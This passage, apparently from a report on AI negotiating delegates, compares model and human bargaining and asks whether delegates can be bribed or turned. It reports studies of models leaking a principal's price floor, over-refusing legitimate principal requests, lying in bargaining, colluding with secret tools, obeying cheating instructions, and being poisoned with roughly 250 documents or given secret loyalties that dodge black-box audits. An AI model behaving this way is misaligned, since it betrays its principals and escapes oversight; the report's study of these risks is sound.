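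People liked the adviser best, with 44% preferring it and 19% preferring the delegate. Yet groups earned significantly more in total only when they had access to the delegate. The model's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own in every version, but people with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored the proposals and went back to the trades they would have made anyway.

Delegating looks less beneficial for the principal than the group totals suggest. The evidence that people who delegated earned more themselves was only suggestive, while players who didn't use the AI earned 21.6% more surplus. The delegate made offers that benefited everybody, which is useful in a team but less so for someone bargaining with a rival. Human approval also seems purely harmful here, because nobody was trying to manipulate the model. If a counterparty had tricked the AI into a bad trade,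 overruling it might have saved the player money.

### Why one study found models inflexible

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) judge language models much more harshly than PieArena does. They argue that language models bargain rigidly, ignore which side has the stronger position, and don't get better at negotiating as models improve.

One comparison uses the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller's floor is $225,000 and the buyer's ceiling is $235,000, so the surplus is $10,000. The human results come from an earlier dataset. Each of four models negotiated 100 times with a copy of itself, using similar instructions. People settled at a median of $230,000, which split the surplus evenly. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000, which gave the buyer all of it. When selling, several models often revealed their floor early, although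 they were told not to.

The researchers also varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. A buyer with a good alternative and plenty of time should get a lower price. But when o4-mini's prompt included details of the house, the median price with such a buyer was $235,000, so the buyer gained nothing from the advantage. When the seller had the advantage, the median was lower, at $226,300. The paper's text and table give different counts of how often some models ended at one extreme of the range, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

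Much of the conflict with PieArena comes from the choice of models. Shah and colleagues tested only small models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. The two studies agree where they overlap. In PieArena's job-offer case, o4-mini at a high-effort setting scored 0.780, significantly below the students' 0.874. GPT-4.1, the larger version of two of the models in the house sale, also scored significantly below the students. Results from four small models can't show whether better models negotiate better, but PieArena tested a wider range. When its models had to compute what a deal was worth, GPT-4.1 was right 5.4% of the time, GPT-5 99.6% and GPT-5.2 100%.

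Shah and colleagues may still be partly right that general ability doesn't produce bargaining skill by itself. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the students in the job-offer case when it had no planning aid. In contests between different models, GPT-5 ranked first of 13 with and without the aid, while the newer GPT-5.2 ranked third without it and ninth with it.

The tasks also differ. When a model sells to its own copy and only the price is open, the buyer gains whatever the seller loses. If the model always settles at the seller's floor, it gets none of the surplus as seller and all of it as buyer. Its average across both roles is half the surplus, the same as for the people who met in the middle. The house sale is therefore good evidence that these models failed to adjust to their position and gave away private information, but weak evidence that they would get less than people would against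 the same opponent.

### Supply contracts

Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) report in *Brave new procurement deals* that procurement professionals are using the first AI negotiators for non-critical items. Experiments on supply contracts are therefore closer to current practice than those on house sales or coloured chips.

In one matched study, Kirshner and colleagues had models negotiate with each other as a retailer and a supplier, agreeing on an order quantity and a wholesale price before they knew what demand would be. They compared the price, quantity, efficiency and supplier's share of profit with those of people in a 2021 experiment by Davis and Hyndman. The models bargained much as people do, according to *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior*, a summary by the warehouse-systems company Interlake Mecalux. Because the models faced other models, this result doesn't establish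 that they would bargain as well as a human opponent.

Chen and Huang (2026) tested this more directly, with human retailers bargaining against AI suppliers. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) summarises their results: in most conditions the deals resembled those that people make with each other, but the AI suppliers got higher prices and a larger share of the surplus when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. This advantage is surprising because a language model might be expected to gain most from free conversation. People may find it hard to price the risk of unsold stock when they can't talk the offer through, but the summary doesn't establish this.

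The 9,840 supply negotiations run by Liang and Xu don't compare models with people, because models filled both roles and the benchmark was an equilibrium. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) call the wider evidence mixed, with some studies finding that people and AI negotiate in much the same way and others finding important differences. This is roughly what one would expect, because the results above depend so much on the model, the prompt and the opponent.

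### What people offer an AI

A delegate's results depend on both how well it bargains and how the other side treats it, and people may treat an AI worse than a person who bargains the same way.

Fu and colleagues tested 78 participants and GPT-5.4 in the same negotiation in a laboratory in Osaka in March 2026. Two players divide 100 points. The first player makes an offer, and if the second refuses, the second makes a counteroffer. If the first refuses that, the first makes a final offer, and if the second refuses it, both get nothing. Each stage of delay reduces the first player's points to 60% of their value and the second player's to 40%.

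Players who cared only about points could work backwards from the last stage. There the first player could keep almost everything, which after two delays is worth $0.6^2 \times 100 = 36$. At the middle stage the second player would have to match that by offering 60, which after one delay is worth $0.6 \times 60 = 36$. The second player would keep the other 40, worth $0.4 \times 40 = 16$ after the same delay. So the first player can open with an offer of about 16, and the second should accept.

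People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points when the second player was a person and 38.2 when it was GPT-5.4. Of the 130 opening offers in each condition, 27 split the points equally with a person and 9 did so with the AI. People accepted unequal offers from the AI (86.0%) at about the same rate as those from other people (85.3%).

In another condition, the AI's points could count towards a participant's pay. The experimenters didn't say outright that generosity to the AI might help someone else, but participants could work it out. Participants accepted 97.6% of the AI's unequal offers, but their own offers to it hardly changed, averaging 38.3. This condition is the closest to delegation, because a delegate's gains belong to its principal. People seem to have been reluctant to punish an AI at someone else's expense, but don't seem to have felt much need to be generous to it. Each condition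 had only 26 participants, who made several decisions each, so these results are less certain than if every offer had involved a different person.

GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of exactly 40 in 253 of 260 cases. Knowing this helps an opponent little in such a short game, but the predictability could hurt GPT-5.4 in a longer one. GPT-5.4 also turned down 41 offers, and in 40 of those cases its counteroffer would have left it with less than it had just refused. For example, if it refused 30 and proposed to keep 42, close to its average demand, the 42 would be worth only 16.8 after the delay.

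People made the same costly choice in 11 of 15 refusals when negotiating with other people and in all 18 refusals of the AI's opening offers. Economists usually interpret this choice in people as a willingness to pay to punish unfairness. A principal may not want a delegate, human or model, to spend the principal's money on that.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of labelling a negotiator as AI. Their 2,234 participants played in groups of three, and the screen described each opponent as "Human" or "AI", although people made every decision. In each of ten rounds, a group divided 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing.

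In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled human (£0.725 against £0.879). They were left out of the final agreement a little more often, but Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to worse terms when they were included. The difference was clearest in opening offers. Players labelled human who faced one opponent with each label offered an average of 3.33 points to the "Human" and 2.39 to the "AI". The earnings gap didn't shrink noticeably over ten rounds, even though participants had time to see how the supposed AI behaved.

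Telling groups that the AI was acting for a human barely changed the gap, which was £0.148 per round for them and £0.160 for groups told that the AI was independent. The estimate is imprecise enough that the delegate description could have halved the gap. The small difference fits the Osaka result fairly well, since a human beneficiary didn't raise offers there either.

The penalty seems larger in the group game than in Osaka, where opening offers to the AI were about 8% lower. That may be because a player in a group of three can threaten to make a deal with someone else. If so, an AI delegate would be at a greater disadvantage in a coalition negotiation than in talks between two parties. The disadvantage might be smaller if every side sent an AI, since players earned £0.768 on average when everyone in the group was labelled as AI, not far below the £0.805 when everyone was labelled as human.

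Other wording might change how people respond. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation in a live auction*, had 1,395 people compete in an auction where both bidders pay their final bids but only the higher bidder wins the prize. They varied the description of the opponent independently of who the opponent was, without saying anything false. The label "an AI" had no detectable effect on the typical price. Telling participants that the opponent was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the typical price by 8.8% of the prize's value, while telling them that it was or might be a human raised it by 6.7%. Bidders in this auction don't make each other offers, so it isn't a negotiation and the result doesn't contradict the penalty in the group game. It does suggest that a principal should care how its delegate is described to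 the other side.

A principal may have to disclose that its delegate is an AI. Ferraz and Houf note that the European Union's AI Act requires people to be told when they interact with an AI system, but leaves open exactly what they should be told. A principal comparing delegates should therefore test the AI with people who know it is an AI. If, hypothetically, a model gets 55% of the surplus when people think it is human and 48% when they know it is an AI, a principal who has to disclose it should expect 48%. The counterparty has merely offered less, so the smaller share isn't an exploitation loss.

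### Who and what the experiments leave out

None of the people in these experiments negotiated as a diplomat. They were business students, Osaka university students and American adults recruited online. The PieArena students come closest to professionals. Zhu and colleagues say that trained students at this level perform comparably to professional negotiators, but they cite only a 2011 article by Uta Herbst and Sabine Schwarz, which is thin support for such an important claim. Even if it holds for business bargaining, it may not hold for diplomats, who may know the other side's history and have spent years on one subject. If professionals would have got more than the students' 39.7% in the property sale, part of GPT-5's lead reflects the choice of opponent.

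The people also worked alone, whereas in a negotiating team one member can do the calculations while another watches the other side. A planning aid gave GPT-5 something a little like a staff, but the students it negotiated with had no such help. Giving people a calculator and an adviser might narrow the gap, although people in *Choose Your Agent* often ignored good advice.

PieArena allowed only six rounds of messages and the trading game only nine turns, and each side knew exactly what every outcome was worth to it. Real principals often don't know how much they would give up on one issue to gain on another, and their delegation may have to find out during the talks. Zhu and colleagues list unclear preferences and coalitions among the things that PieArena doesn't yet cover. Longer talks might favour the model, which doesn't get tired, or the people, who can build trust over months and remember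 earlier promises.

The models in these studies are also out of date, with none from the second half of 2026. The newest to face people was GPT-5.4, in the March experiment in Osaka, and it played only a simple division game at its default settings. Newer models are probably better at ordinary bargaining, given the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, but GPT-5.2's uneven ranking is a reason not to assume so.

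Ordinary bargaining included some deception, often more when only the price was at stake. In PieArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5's judged rate of lying was 23.3% with several issues and 50.4% with price alone. But the task in these studies was never to find a flaw in a particular opponent and build a strategy around it, so the results can't measure exploitability. Students playing for course credit and a lottery prize also had little reason to spend weeks searching for a sentence that would make GPT-5 concede.

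## Can a delegate be bribed or turned?

In all those experiments, the negotiators worked for their own side. But a counterparty with money or patience can bribe a delegate or otherwise turn it, meaning make it serve somebody else, for instance through blackmail or an appeal to its beliefs. The delegate's skill doesn't protect the principal against either. A skilled delegate that has changed sides may even be more dangerous than an unskilled one, because it can defend a bad deal convincingly at home.

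### Four human cases

In 1670 Louis XIV of France secured English help against the Dutch Republic by paying England's king, Charles II. In the secret Treaty of Dover, Charles promised to give military support to a French invasion and later to become a Catholic. Louis promised him at least £200,000 a year (accounts of the sum differ), with a bonus when Charles announced his conversion. Charles hoped the money would make him less dependent on Parliament. England went to war with the Dutch in 1672.

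Whether Louis exploited anybody depends on who the principal was. If it was Charles, he sold his own policy at a price he liked. If it was the country, its highest representative took a private income from the other side in exchange for a war. The secrecy makes the second reading more convincing, since Charles had little reason to hide payments that Parliament would have approved of. France also paid Sweden for support, under a 1672 treaty that promised 400,000 rixdollars a year in peacetime and 600,000 in wartime. But that money was for the Swedish army, so it looks more like an ordinary concession between states than a bribe.

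Charles still needed Parliament's money to fight, and by early 1674 Parliament would grant no more, so England made peace. The secret clauses stayed largely unknown until historians published them more than a century later.

The case of John Ashe is more recent and less settled. Ashe, a diplomat from Antigua and Barbuda, was president of the United Nations General Assembly in 2013 and 2014. American prosecutors alleged that Ng Lap Seng, a property developer from Macau, paid him about $500,000 through intermediaries. Ng wanted the UN's backing for a conference centre in Macau, and according to the prosecutors he got an official UN document supporting it. They charged Ashe with tax offences, but he died in June 2016 before any trial, so no court decided whether he was guilty. A jury convicted Ng of bribery in 2017. The document he allegedly paid for supported a building project and was far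 less significant than a treaty.

Victor Manuel Rocha, a former US diplomat, admitted that he had acted as an illegal agent of Cuba for some 40 years. He ran the American embassy in Argentina from 1997 to 2000 and was then ambassador to Bolivia until 2002. US officials arrested him in December 2023, after he had talked about his work for Cuba to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Cuban contact, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He seems to have acted out of political belief more than for money. Little is publicly known about what Cuba obtained from him, so nobody outside the two governments can quantify the loss.

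In the fourth case, the KGB, the Soviet security service, used sex to try to compromise Maurice Dejean, the French ambassador in Moscow. It told Yuri Krotkov, a screenwriter who worked for it, to seduce Dejean's wife, while several women seduced Dejean. The KGB presumably wanted a hold over him for later. Krotkov defected to the West in September 1963 and described the operation. He said he felt guilty about the suicide of Louis Guibaud, a French military attaché in Moscow whom the KGB had reportedly also tried to blackmail. France recalled Dejean, but no court tried him, and there is no public proof that he gave the Soviets anything. Much of the story depends on Krotkov's account.

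The evidence in these cases came from a defector, an undercover agent, a criminal investigation and old archives. As far as the public record shows, none of them came to light because someone at home thought an agreement was suspiciously bad.

### What protects a human delegate

A delegate weighing up a bribe $b$ will accept it, roughly, when

$$b > qL + m,$$

where $q$ is the chance of discovery, $L$ is what the delegate would lose if discovered (a job, a pension, perhaps freedom), and $m$ is the extra payment needed to overcome the delegate's conscience. Suppose a delegate would lose $2 million if caught, expects a one in four chance of that, and has a conscience worth $500,000. The bribe must then exceed $1 million. A supplier who hopes to gain an extra $50,000 on a contract won't pay that much. A state that wants permanent control of a strait would pay it easily, and no realistic salary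 would change this.

Most familiar defences change one of these terms. Good pay and a pension raise $L$. Audits of bank accounts raise $q$. Vetting, the background check before an appointment, is meant to select people with high $m$ and exclude people with debts or secrets that make them easy to pressure. Rotation, which moves diplomats to a new post every few years, gives the other side less time to build a relationship.

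Rocha's career shows the limits of all this. A believer may have a negative $m$, meaning he would pay to be allowed to help, so a good salary gives no protection. Vetting failed to stop Rocha for decades, and rotating him between countries didn't change his loyalty to Cuba. Blackmail also fits the formula badly. The KGB could threaten Dejean with a loss instead of offering him a gain, and a well-paid ambassador with a good reputation has more to lose from a scandal than a clerk.

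Divided authority works differently, by increasing the number of people the other side must corrupt. The briber also risks being reported with each approach. If each person has a 30% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that three in a row keep quiet is $0.7^3$, or about 34%. The protection is weaker if one of them is the others' boss, or if they all share the same political sympathies. Still, this defence worked in the 1670s, when Parliament refused money for the war without needing to know about the pension.

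No figure exists for how often diplomats are corrupt, so we can't compare their rate with one for AI systems. Only discovered cases can be counted, and Rocha would have counted as an honest diplomat in any survey before 2023. Nor do we know what share of offenders investigators catch. Twenty discovered cases in some period would mean 40 corrupt negotiators if investigators catch half of all offenders, or 1,000 if they catch one in fifty.

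### What parking tickets can measure

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied unpaid parking fines, a kind of misconduct by diplomats that could be counted in full. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let UN officials in Manhattan ignore these fines without legal risk. In the formula above, $qL$ was close to zero and only something like conscience restrained them. The officials came from all over the world but parked in the same city under the same rules, so differences in local law can't explain differences in their behaviour.

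Diplomats from countries that surveys rated as highly corrupt accumulated significantly more unpaid parking violations. In 2002 the authorities gained the power to confiscate offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid violations dropped sharply. *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the study by Fisman and Miguel, also found that the differences between countries persisted over time. Officials from countries where the public had a less favourable view of the United States also committed more violations.

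This is good evidence that diplomats differ in how they behave when nobody can punish them, and that most respond quickly when somebody can. It is very weak evidence about treaties. Nobody pays a diplomat to park illegally, and doing so harms New York rather than the diplomat's own government. Illegal parking is also done in the open, while bribery depends on secrecy. A diplomat who ignores parking fines might be horrified at the idea of selling a negotiating position, and Rocha had good reason to pay his fines and avoid attention.

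### Offering a model something

A language model has no salary, pension, career or marriage, so the other side can't bribe it with money or blackmail it over an affair. But models learn from human writing, in which people respond to rewards, and they could imitate that response without wanting anything. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts theories of human fraud to AI agents and lists incentive as one of four conditions that may lead an agent to deceive, along with pressure, opportunity and conflict.

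Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested career inducements on current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model played an auditor estimating one item in a company's accounts. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who wouldn't pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. After the model gave its estimate, the company's finance chief objected, without new evidence, that it was too high or too low. In some versions he added that the company would soon be recruiting and was impressed with the model's work. In others he added an irrelevant remark of similar length, to control for message length. The partner in charge of the audit made similar objections and hinted at a promotion.

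The hints never made the models give way more. Across twelve configurations, models that received a hint moved less towards the challenger's view than those that received the irrelevant remark, by 5.8% of the distance between the company's figure and the audit team's. They were also 41 percentage points more likely to report the matter to someone senior and 59 points more likely to call it a threat to their independence or something similar. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 called the job hint a "self-interest threat to my independence". The models were much less suspicious of promotion hints from their own boss, and Opus never called those a threat.

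A delegate that reports bribes is useful because each attempt warns the principal. But Wang's test was mild. The finance chief hinted at a job but never offered a trade, and he asked only once. Both hints also praised the model's work, and for several models Wang couldn't separate the effect of the hint from that of the praise. Auditors have a published code that lists a job offer from a client as a threat, so the models may have recognised a textbook situation. A model prompted to negotiate might not recall any such code. Wang didn't give people the same task, so the experiment can't show that models resist inducements better than human auditors. The earlier evidence on humans that Wang reviews is mixed, and in one study career concerns made auditors more cautious about important clients.

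A job is an odd thing to offer a model, and a more natural inducement is help with the goal in its prompt. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) examines this by offering competing models a secret tool for colluding. Some accepted it while acknowledging that it was unfair. How often they accepted varied with their objective and the wording of the offer. A model that refuses a tool described as unfair may accept the same tool if the description leaves that out.

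These models cheated their competitors, which isn't the same as betraying a principal, but the two can coincide when the principal has set a poor goal. For example, a company might reward a purchasing model for the number of contracts it closes. A supplier could then offer to sign fifty contracts today if the model stops haggling over price. If the model accepted, it would be doing what its instructions reward, and the company would lose money, much as it would with a human buyer on a badly designed bonus.

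Models can also act out corruption when a simulation gives them the opportunity. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), where AI agents run simulated governments, the examples of malpractice include fuel smugglers who bribe transport officers to divert shipments. The researchers had planned versions without private messages or without money transfers but hadn't yet run them, so it isn't clear which feature of the simulation matters. Bribery in a simulated government is also poor evidence of what a model would do when negotiating for a real principal.

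### Disloyalty without a bribe

A model may act against its client without a bribe, because developers train it to help whoever is talking to it, which in a negotiation is the counterparty. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of a model acting for a car seller who asks for $15,000 but would privately accept $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest price the seller would take, and the model tells him, though a human agent who did this would look as if he had been bribed.

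Li and Shi tested 13 models on conversations of this kind and on harmless requests from the principal, so that a model couldn't score well by refusing everything. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of runs. Three failed in more than half, and almost all of their failures were refusals of things the principal legitimately wanted. In 18% of runs on new test items, the better group revealed something the principal had withheld.

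A fixed prompt with seven rules about loyalty kept the better models' failure rates at or below 20%, but neither the prompt nor extra training eliminated the trade-off between leaking and refusing. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that refusing everything isn't loyalty, since a loyal delegate still has to complete the task, and that a disclosure can't be undone. Li works for Pine AI, which sells this type of agent, so he has an interest in the problem seeming both important and manageable.

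Human delegates rarely reveal a price floor just to be helpful. AI agents are probably more prone to this kind of disloyalty than people, at least people with some training, though Li and Shi didn't test any. However, a developer may be able to reduce this failure in an AI agent, whereas nobody knows how to remove greed or fear from human delegates.

### Turning a model before the talks

A counterparty that can't bribe the model can approach the company that trains it (largely on text from the public web), whoever runs it on their computers, or whoever writes its instructions. Each of them may be able to change whose interests the model serves. Nobody has to persuade the model to switch sides, because it may have served the counterparty from the start.

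The most indirect way to turn an AI delegate is through its training data. An attacker can "poison" the data with documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour, which appears only when a particular trigger occurs in the text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many such documents it takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of different sizes from scratch. The largest had 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns.

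Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model at every size they tried, although the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents weren't enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team planted a different behaviour in the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

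This is worrying mostly because the attacker has to control so little. In the main experiment, though, the trigger only made the model produce gibberish, which would make a delegate useless rather than disloyal. A planted habit of conceding too much to one state would have to work in many different conversations and still look like normal bargaining. That is presumably harder to teach, so the 250 figure shouldn't be applied to it. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour in one of the team's smaller experiments. Leading models are also much larger than the ones the team trained.

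In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained test models to favour one politician in certain conversations. Testers who could only question the models rarely detected this loyalty, but checks of the training data did find planted examples.

The people who write a model's instructions are a simpler target. The prompt may contain the reservation point, which an employee who can read it could sell. An employee who can edit the prompt could also sell changes to it. Instructions about patience mattered so much in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations that a bribed employee might do real damage just by making the delegate a little less patient, without ever instructing it to lose.

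Replacing a human diplomat with an AI delegate removes one person who could be bribed, but the principal's own staff can still be bribed. It also adds the employees of the model's developer and host, whom the principal didn't choose and usually can't vet. Whether this leaves more or fewer people worth bribing depends on the arrangement. A government that runs its own copy of a model on its own computers doesn't need an outside host, but it still depends on whoever trained the model.

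### When the principal is the dishonest one

In Charles II's case the corruption began with the king, and his subordinates carried it out. The Earl of Arlington led the secret negotiations for him and could have refused. An experiment in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model in Arlington's position would be less likely to refuse than a person.

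In one task, a die was rolled ten times and participants were paid according to the numbers reported, so reporting a six every time earned the most. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to do the reporting, then gave those instructions to 975 other people and to language models. The human delegates had a financial incentive to follow their instructions. In a second task, about tax, hiding income took money away from the Red Cross.

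When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, people followed them about 25% to 40% of the time. The models followed them about 95% of the time in the dice task and about 60% in the tax task. Both groups overwhelmingly followed requests to be honest. The gap remained when Köbis and colleagues gave each group the instructions written for the other, so differences in wording don't explain it.

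Warnings reduced cheating, but a general reminder about fairness and integrity did little, and three of the four models still cheated in most cases with the dice. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the principal's own instructions, worked best. A dishonest principal is unlikely to add one, so the developer or host would have to do it for each kind of task.

The models date from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), and newer ones may refuse more. But *I must delete the evidence* (2026), which tests models whose goals for a company conflict with the law, still reports a gap in their training. The newer models Wang tested objected to an improper inducement from a client, but this is different from testing whether they would refuse an improper order from their principal.

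People also seem more willing to cheat through a delegate when they don't have to spell it out. Köbis and colleagues found that about 95% of people reported dice rolls honestly when they did it themselves. When they delegated to a simple program by writing explicit rules, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they could instead set a dial between accuracy and profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. An instruction like "Get me the best price you can" also leaves the method unstated, and a principal who would never tell a diplomat to invent a rival offer might be content not to ask how a model got a good deal.

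A delegate who obeys a dishonest principal is loyal in the narrow sense, so that principal is not being exploited. Such obedience still matters here because the person giving the orders may not be the true principal. If a foreign power has bought a president or a chief executive, the last protection for the country or the shareholders is a subordinate who refuses the orders or discloses them. The dice and tax results suggest that human subordinates often refuse and that models refused much less often.

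This argument has limits, because a corrupt order in a negotiation need not look corrupt. An order to "settle at 130" gives a human delegate no obvious moral reason to refuse, although an experienced one might ask why. And people who refuse to cheat for a few cents might well obey a president. Still, a corrupt leader with an AI delegate would need fewer accomplices than Charles did, so fewer people could later reveal the scheme, for example in memoirs.

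### Cost, access and reach

Finding the right human delegate to approach takes time, and a failed approach may end in a diplomatic scandal. With an AI delegate, the other side can make an improper offer in a sentence, with almost no effort, and can try many wordings. Evidence from Wang suggests that such offers mostly fail and often get reported, so they are a greater risk to a principal if nobody reads the reports.

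Human and AI delegates also face different attackers. Any rich businessman can try to bribe a diplomat, while a long operation like the one against Dejean takes an intelligence service. Almost anyone can publish documents that might end up in a model's training data, but few could be confident that this would make the model loyal in a useful way. The people best placed to do that are the developer's staff and anyone who can bribe, infiltrate or legally compel them. This is a serious problem for a small state negotiating with the developer's home government, which could influence how the small state's own delegate is trained.

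A bribe reaches one delegate, and Rocha could serve in only one embassy at a time. A loyalty planted in training goes into every copy of the model, so its cost is spread across all the negotiations those copies conduct. If, to use invented figures, bribing an ambassador cost $1 million and turning a model cost $50 million, turning the model would be cheaper for anyone who wanted to influence more than 50 delegates.

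For a single permanent agreement, it matters less how many negotiations an attack can reach or how much it costs. A state bargaining over something worth billions can afford either attack, but it still needs access. To make that harder, the principal can let only a few people access the prompt, have a second model from an unrelated developer check the terms, and require approval from officials who don't take orders from the person who wrote the instructions. The other side could bribe those officials too, but it would have to find them and risk being reported.

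## How much do fatigue, ego and bias cost human negotiators?

A delegate who would never take a bribe can still lose much of the surplus through pride, tiredness or bad judgement. The earlier comparison of a human and an AI delegate used an assumed figure of 12% for the share of the surplus that the human loses in ordinary talks. Psychologists and economists have measured several of the weaknesses behind such losses, mostly by studying students.

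### The first number

Anchoring is the influence of a first number on later judgements and offers. In the sale with a floor of 100 and a ceiling of 200, suppose the seller's delegate plans to ask for 180. The buyer opens at 110, the delegate loses confidence and asks for 165, and the two meet halfway at 137.5. If the delegate had asked for 180 as planned, the midpoint would have been 145.

In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) found in each of three experiments that whichever side made the first offer got the better outcome. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on information inconsistent with that offer, namely the opponent's alternatives, the opponent's reservation point, or their own target.

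The finding has held up well. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues combined 90 studies with 16,334 participants in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, and found that first movers did better by 0.42 standard deviations on average. If prices in the example sale typically varied by about 15 around their average, moving first would be worth roughly 6. Put another way, first movers come out ahead in about 60% of negotiations, according to IMD's *The start of the deal*.

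An ambitious first offer had a much larger effect on the terms than a moderate one (1.14 standard deviations), but this counts only talks that ended in a deal. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School objects that past research sometimes left out failed talks, and that people in experiments may be keener to agree than real negotiators (Program on Negotiation, *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*). Failed talks could cancel the gain from an aggressive opening. If it raises a buyer's share from 50 to 58 but cuts the chance of a deal from 95% to 80%, the buyer's average gain falls from 47.5 to 46.4. Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious openings led to more failed talks, though they had only 13 estimates of this, compared with 187 for the effect on the terms.

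They also ran two new experiments with 2,121 people, which reproduced both the benefits and the harm. The first offer seems to work mainly by directing attention. Someone who sees a house listed at $750,000 starts to notice the spacious garden and oak floors that might justify the price. The effects were smaller when the negotiation had more issues, so a treaty with forty articles is probably less vulnerable to them than the sale of a flat.

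Opening low is ordinary bargaining, but supporting the low number with an invented valuation would be exploitation.

### Seeing conflict where there is none

Many negotiators start by assuming that whatever helps the other side must hurt them. Thompson and Hastie, in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, found strong evidence of this in people's numerical estimates, ratings and what they said while thinking aloud. Many corrected the belief during the talks and discovered ways for both sides to gain, while those who didn't correct it earned less.

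A related mistake is to miss that both sides want the same outcome on an issue. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that a substantial number of negotiators did this and settled for worse agreements than they could have had. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017), a teaching article, describes a simulation in which Thompson gave both sides the same preference on two of the eight issues. 39% of pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of those two. Pairs who did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side.

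Several other teams reported the same false beliefs in the 1980s and 1990s. How much money these beliefs cost negotiators is less certain, because skilled negotiators may understand the other side better and also earn more for other reasons. Even the trained students in PieArena missed about an eighth of the surplus.

A counterparty can also exploit this weakness. Suppose both sides in a sale want delivery in May, and the seller's delegate says so first. The buyer claims that May is very awkward, then agrees to it in return for 10 off the price. Petrowsky and colleagues cite research on this tactic of feigning a conflict to extract concessions. A delegate who already believes that the two sides want opposite things will find the complaint easy to believe, and may be pleased with the trade.

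### Fairness as each side sees it

People also tend to think a fair outcome is one that favours them. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found this bias in a simulated wage dispute, where negotiators faced a costly strike if they couldn't agree.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, measured what such a bias can cost. They had 98 MBA students negotiate in pairs over a motorcyclist's $100,000 claim against a driver. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed how much a judge had awarded based on it. They exchanged sealed offers every five minutes for half an hour, and each round without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never settled, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The results counted towards the students' grades.

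In half the pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | List of own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that never settled | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

A pair that never settled paid $50,000 in fees, so that was the most a pair could save by settling at once. Pairs without the list wasted about 55% of this surplus and pairs with it about 27%. The difference, 28% of the surplus, is a rough estimate of how much a few minutes of self-criticism saved. The remaining 27% may have more to do with the rigid bidding procedure, since even unbiased people might hold out for a round or two.

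The sample was small, and the 4% represents a single pair. In a related experiment by the same team and the economist Colin Camerer, described in Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), some people learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, and others only afterwards. Those who knew their side first found it harder to settle, as we would expect if people read evidence in their own favour. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. The effect went in the same direction but was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect, although they judged the replication a success. The bias probably exists, but 28% may well overstate its usual effect.

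Negotiating for somebody else doesn't seem to cure this bias. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, by Stark and Milyavsky, set out to extend earlier research which found that lawyers and law students tend to be overconfident and to make self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a client. Warnings don't help much either. Babcock and colleagues had previously told people about the bias, and those people expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune. A principal would do better to make its delegate write the list than to warn it about the bias.

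### Proposals from a rival

In 1988 the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed that people value an offer less when it seems to come from an adversary, a bias called reactive devaluation. Surf Wiki's *Reactive devaluation* describes an early experiment in which researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. When they attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. If people judged only the content, that figure would be the same when the plan was attributed to a rival.

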